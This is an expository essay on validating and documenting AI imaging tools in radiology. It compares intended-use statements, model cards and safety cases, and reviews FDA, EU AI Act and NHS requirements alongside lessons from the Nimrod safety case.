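An intended-use statement is the manufacturer's description of what a device is for, who should use it and on which patients. Regulators judge the device against it. A model card is a short summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. Like an assurance case, either document can contain validity conditions.

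The College's hypothetical tool for sorting head CT scans, which is not approved for children, is a useful example for comparing them. The entries in the table are invented.

| Document | The condition | Why it is there | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | "For patients aged 18 and over" | Not given | Not given |
| Model card | "Not for patients under 18" | "We trained and tested the model only on adults" | "Do not rely on the output" |
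| Assurance case | Side-claim: "Every scan the tool sorts comes from an adult" | The test report covers only adults, and a child's brain can look different on CT | The claim about accuracy loses its support, and an input check sends the scan straight to a radiologist |

The model card is an improvement mainly because it gives a reason for the limit. The hospital then knows that the limit reflects a lack of tests rather than a known failure, so a test on children might remove it.

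In the College's example, however, nobody breaks the condition. A child's urgent report is late because staff expect the tool to sort a scan that it correctly leaves alone. Neither an intended-use statement nor a model card would normally cover this. If the department's own assurance case included the claim that every urgent head scan gets a prompt report, a reviewer could attach the defeater "staff expect the tool to sort children's scans too". The writers of the case could still overlook that defeater, but they would have to explain how a child's scan gets a prompt report, which would be hard to do without noticing that the tool plays no part.

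Model cards are also easier to recommend than to obtain. The Coalition for Health AI, an American consortium of medical centres, companies and government agencies, publishes free templates for them. In *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* (Vigeant, Tam and colleagues, 2026), seven evaluators scored the coalition's guide and tools. They gave them five out of five for public access but two out of five for operational maturity, which on the paper's scale means that pilots were planned but not carried out.

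In its January 2026 position paper, the Royal College of Radiologists asks manufacturers for cards that summarise the composition and limitations of the training data. A hospital would need the same details about the test data, because a model trained on images from four makes of scanner but tested on one has evidence of its performance on only that make.

### What the rules require

Several rules and guidelines now call for some of this information, though they differ in force.

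| Rule or guidance | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft issued in January 2025 | What a manufacturer should include in its application |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Final version issued in December 2024; plans are optional | Changes that a manufacturer may make without a new application |
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024; duties for AI in medical devices do not yet apply | Technical documents, instructions, human oversight and monitoring |
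| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory in the NHS in England | Clinical safety cases from the manufacturer and the hospital |
| UK software inventory | In force since October 2024 | A list of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation |

In the United States, 97% of AI devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route, according to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025). The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not have to supply independent clinical data. Among 717 radiology devices with public documents, the paper found prospective testing for 33 and testing with a human operator for 56. These counts depend on what the documents disclose, but registered prospective trials also appear to be rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared,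 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) found them for three of 1,059 radiology devices.

The FDA's draft guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, goes further and recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. It also includes an example of a model card. Its recommendations are not binding. In May 2026, *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* still described the guidance as a draft and noted that it treats transparency as an "important factor", not a requirement.

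A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer agree certain updates, and how it will test them, with the FDA in advance. Such a plan could suit validity conditions very well. The developers of the retinal system added a new scanner by collecting scans, retraining one network and testing the result. A plan could specify those steps and a target before scan collection began. In 2024, 28 of the 168 newly authorised devices had such a plan.

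*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) scored the plans for 34 devices on an eight-point scale, and the average was five. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining, which are the details a hospital would most like to know. For nine of the devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary. A plan also covers only the manufacturer's changes to its model, so it would not have covered the upgrade in Aberdeen, which changed the mammography machines but not the model.

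In Europe, a CE mark means a product performs appropriately for its intended use. As Walston and colleagues point out, the mark does not establish that the product is safe for every group of patients, and manufacturers do not have to publish their evidence in a journal. The medical device rules require a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and devices in the highest-risk class, which leaves out most imaging software.

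The AI Act comes closer to requiring a documented regime. The instructions for a high-risk system must state the accuracy the provider tested, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups and its requirements for input data. If manufacturers include scanner upgrades among those circumstances, hospitals will get much of the information they need. As adopted, the Act applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

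The UK inventory requires much less. Departments must list only the company, the product's name, and the software's version and installation dates. These entries would show an update to the model but not a change in its decision threshold. The duty doesn't cover software for MRI and ultrasound, which do not use ionising radiation, though the College suggests including it.

### Safety cases in the NHS

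England requires safety cases for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. In *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services*, Despotou, Ryan and colleagues (2017) explain that a safety case has to show how particular hazards have been dealt with, which completing the activities prescribed by a standard, such as risk assessment, does not do.

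The two standards match how knowledge about an imaging model is divided between the manufacturer, which knows which scanners it tested, and the hospital, which knows which scanners it owns. Someone still has to combine the two records. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore suggests asking suppliers for their safety case report or a summary of their hazard log, and whether they retest the model when a new scanner or image-processing update arrives.

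Despotou and colleagues built an outline safety case for the IT in an emergency department. They paired each step of the service with a guideword for a way it might go wrong. Pairing "prescription order" with "wrong", for example, prompts analysts to consider how a doctor could order the wrong drug and who would notice. The method would work well for imaging. Pairing "sort the head scans" with "omitted" would lead analysts to the child whose scan the tool ignores, and pairing "reconstruction software" with "changed" would lead them to the upgrade in Aberdeen.

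They report that building the case exposed gaps in the evidence and clarified who was responsible for each safeguard. The evaluation is based on their own experience of one example, and they acknowledge that different teams can get different results from this kind of analysis.

The College, citing a 2025 national study by Oskrochi and colleagues, reports that some digital health products do not always meet the required safety standards. A compliant case can also contain a weak argument. In NHS Digital's workshops with two AI manufacturers, both companies inferred safety from performance metrics. A hospital that received such a case would have the required document but little reasoning about how patients could come to harm.

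### Paperwork and confirmation bias

The best-known example of a useless safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed the safety case with the Ministry of Defence not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the danger.

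Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. The company had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and neither the ministry's project team nor its independent adviser prevented the work's sign-off.

A hospital could easily take the same attitude towards an imaging model that has regulatory approval, a high AUC and several years of apparently trouble-free use. It might also copy the manufacturer's hazard log into its own assurance case without checking it against its own equipment.

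Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more fundamental criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. Leveson argued that safety analysis should instead look for ways the system could cause harm. She also observed that most writing in favour of safety cases was opinion or advice on preparing them, with little evidence that they worked. Five years later, Sujan and colleagues reviewed six industries and still found no such evidence.

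Haddon-Cave wanted to improve safety cases rather than abolish them. He thought that a competent one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases", and wanted them to be short, easy to understand, proportionate to the risk and written by people who know the system. Tim Kelly, who helped to develop GSN, had already warned in 2008 about safety cases written to excuse a finished design or left on a shelf. Both blamed bad practice and thought it could be corrected.

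Explicit defeaters are the most direct reply to Leveson, because they make the search for reasons to doubt a system part of writing the case. An eliminative argument even starts from the claim that the system is unsafe, as Leveson recommended. But the same people still write the case. A manufacturer that wants to sell a model can choose defeaters it knows how to refute, and a hospital that has already paid for the model has its own reasons to accept the refutations. Someone with no stake in the purchase, ideally someone who knows the scanners, should therefore add defeaters too.

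The paperwork objection is harder to answer for a small hospital. A department with a dozen AI tools would need a dozen safety cases, and every scanner upgrade could affect several of them. Nobody is likely to check 200 pages at every service visit, so the staff would probably do better to write two pages for each tool, listing the few conditions that matter most, the reason for each, and what to do when one isn't met. The medical physicist who looks after the scanners could check those pages at each visit.
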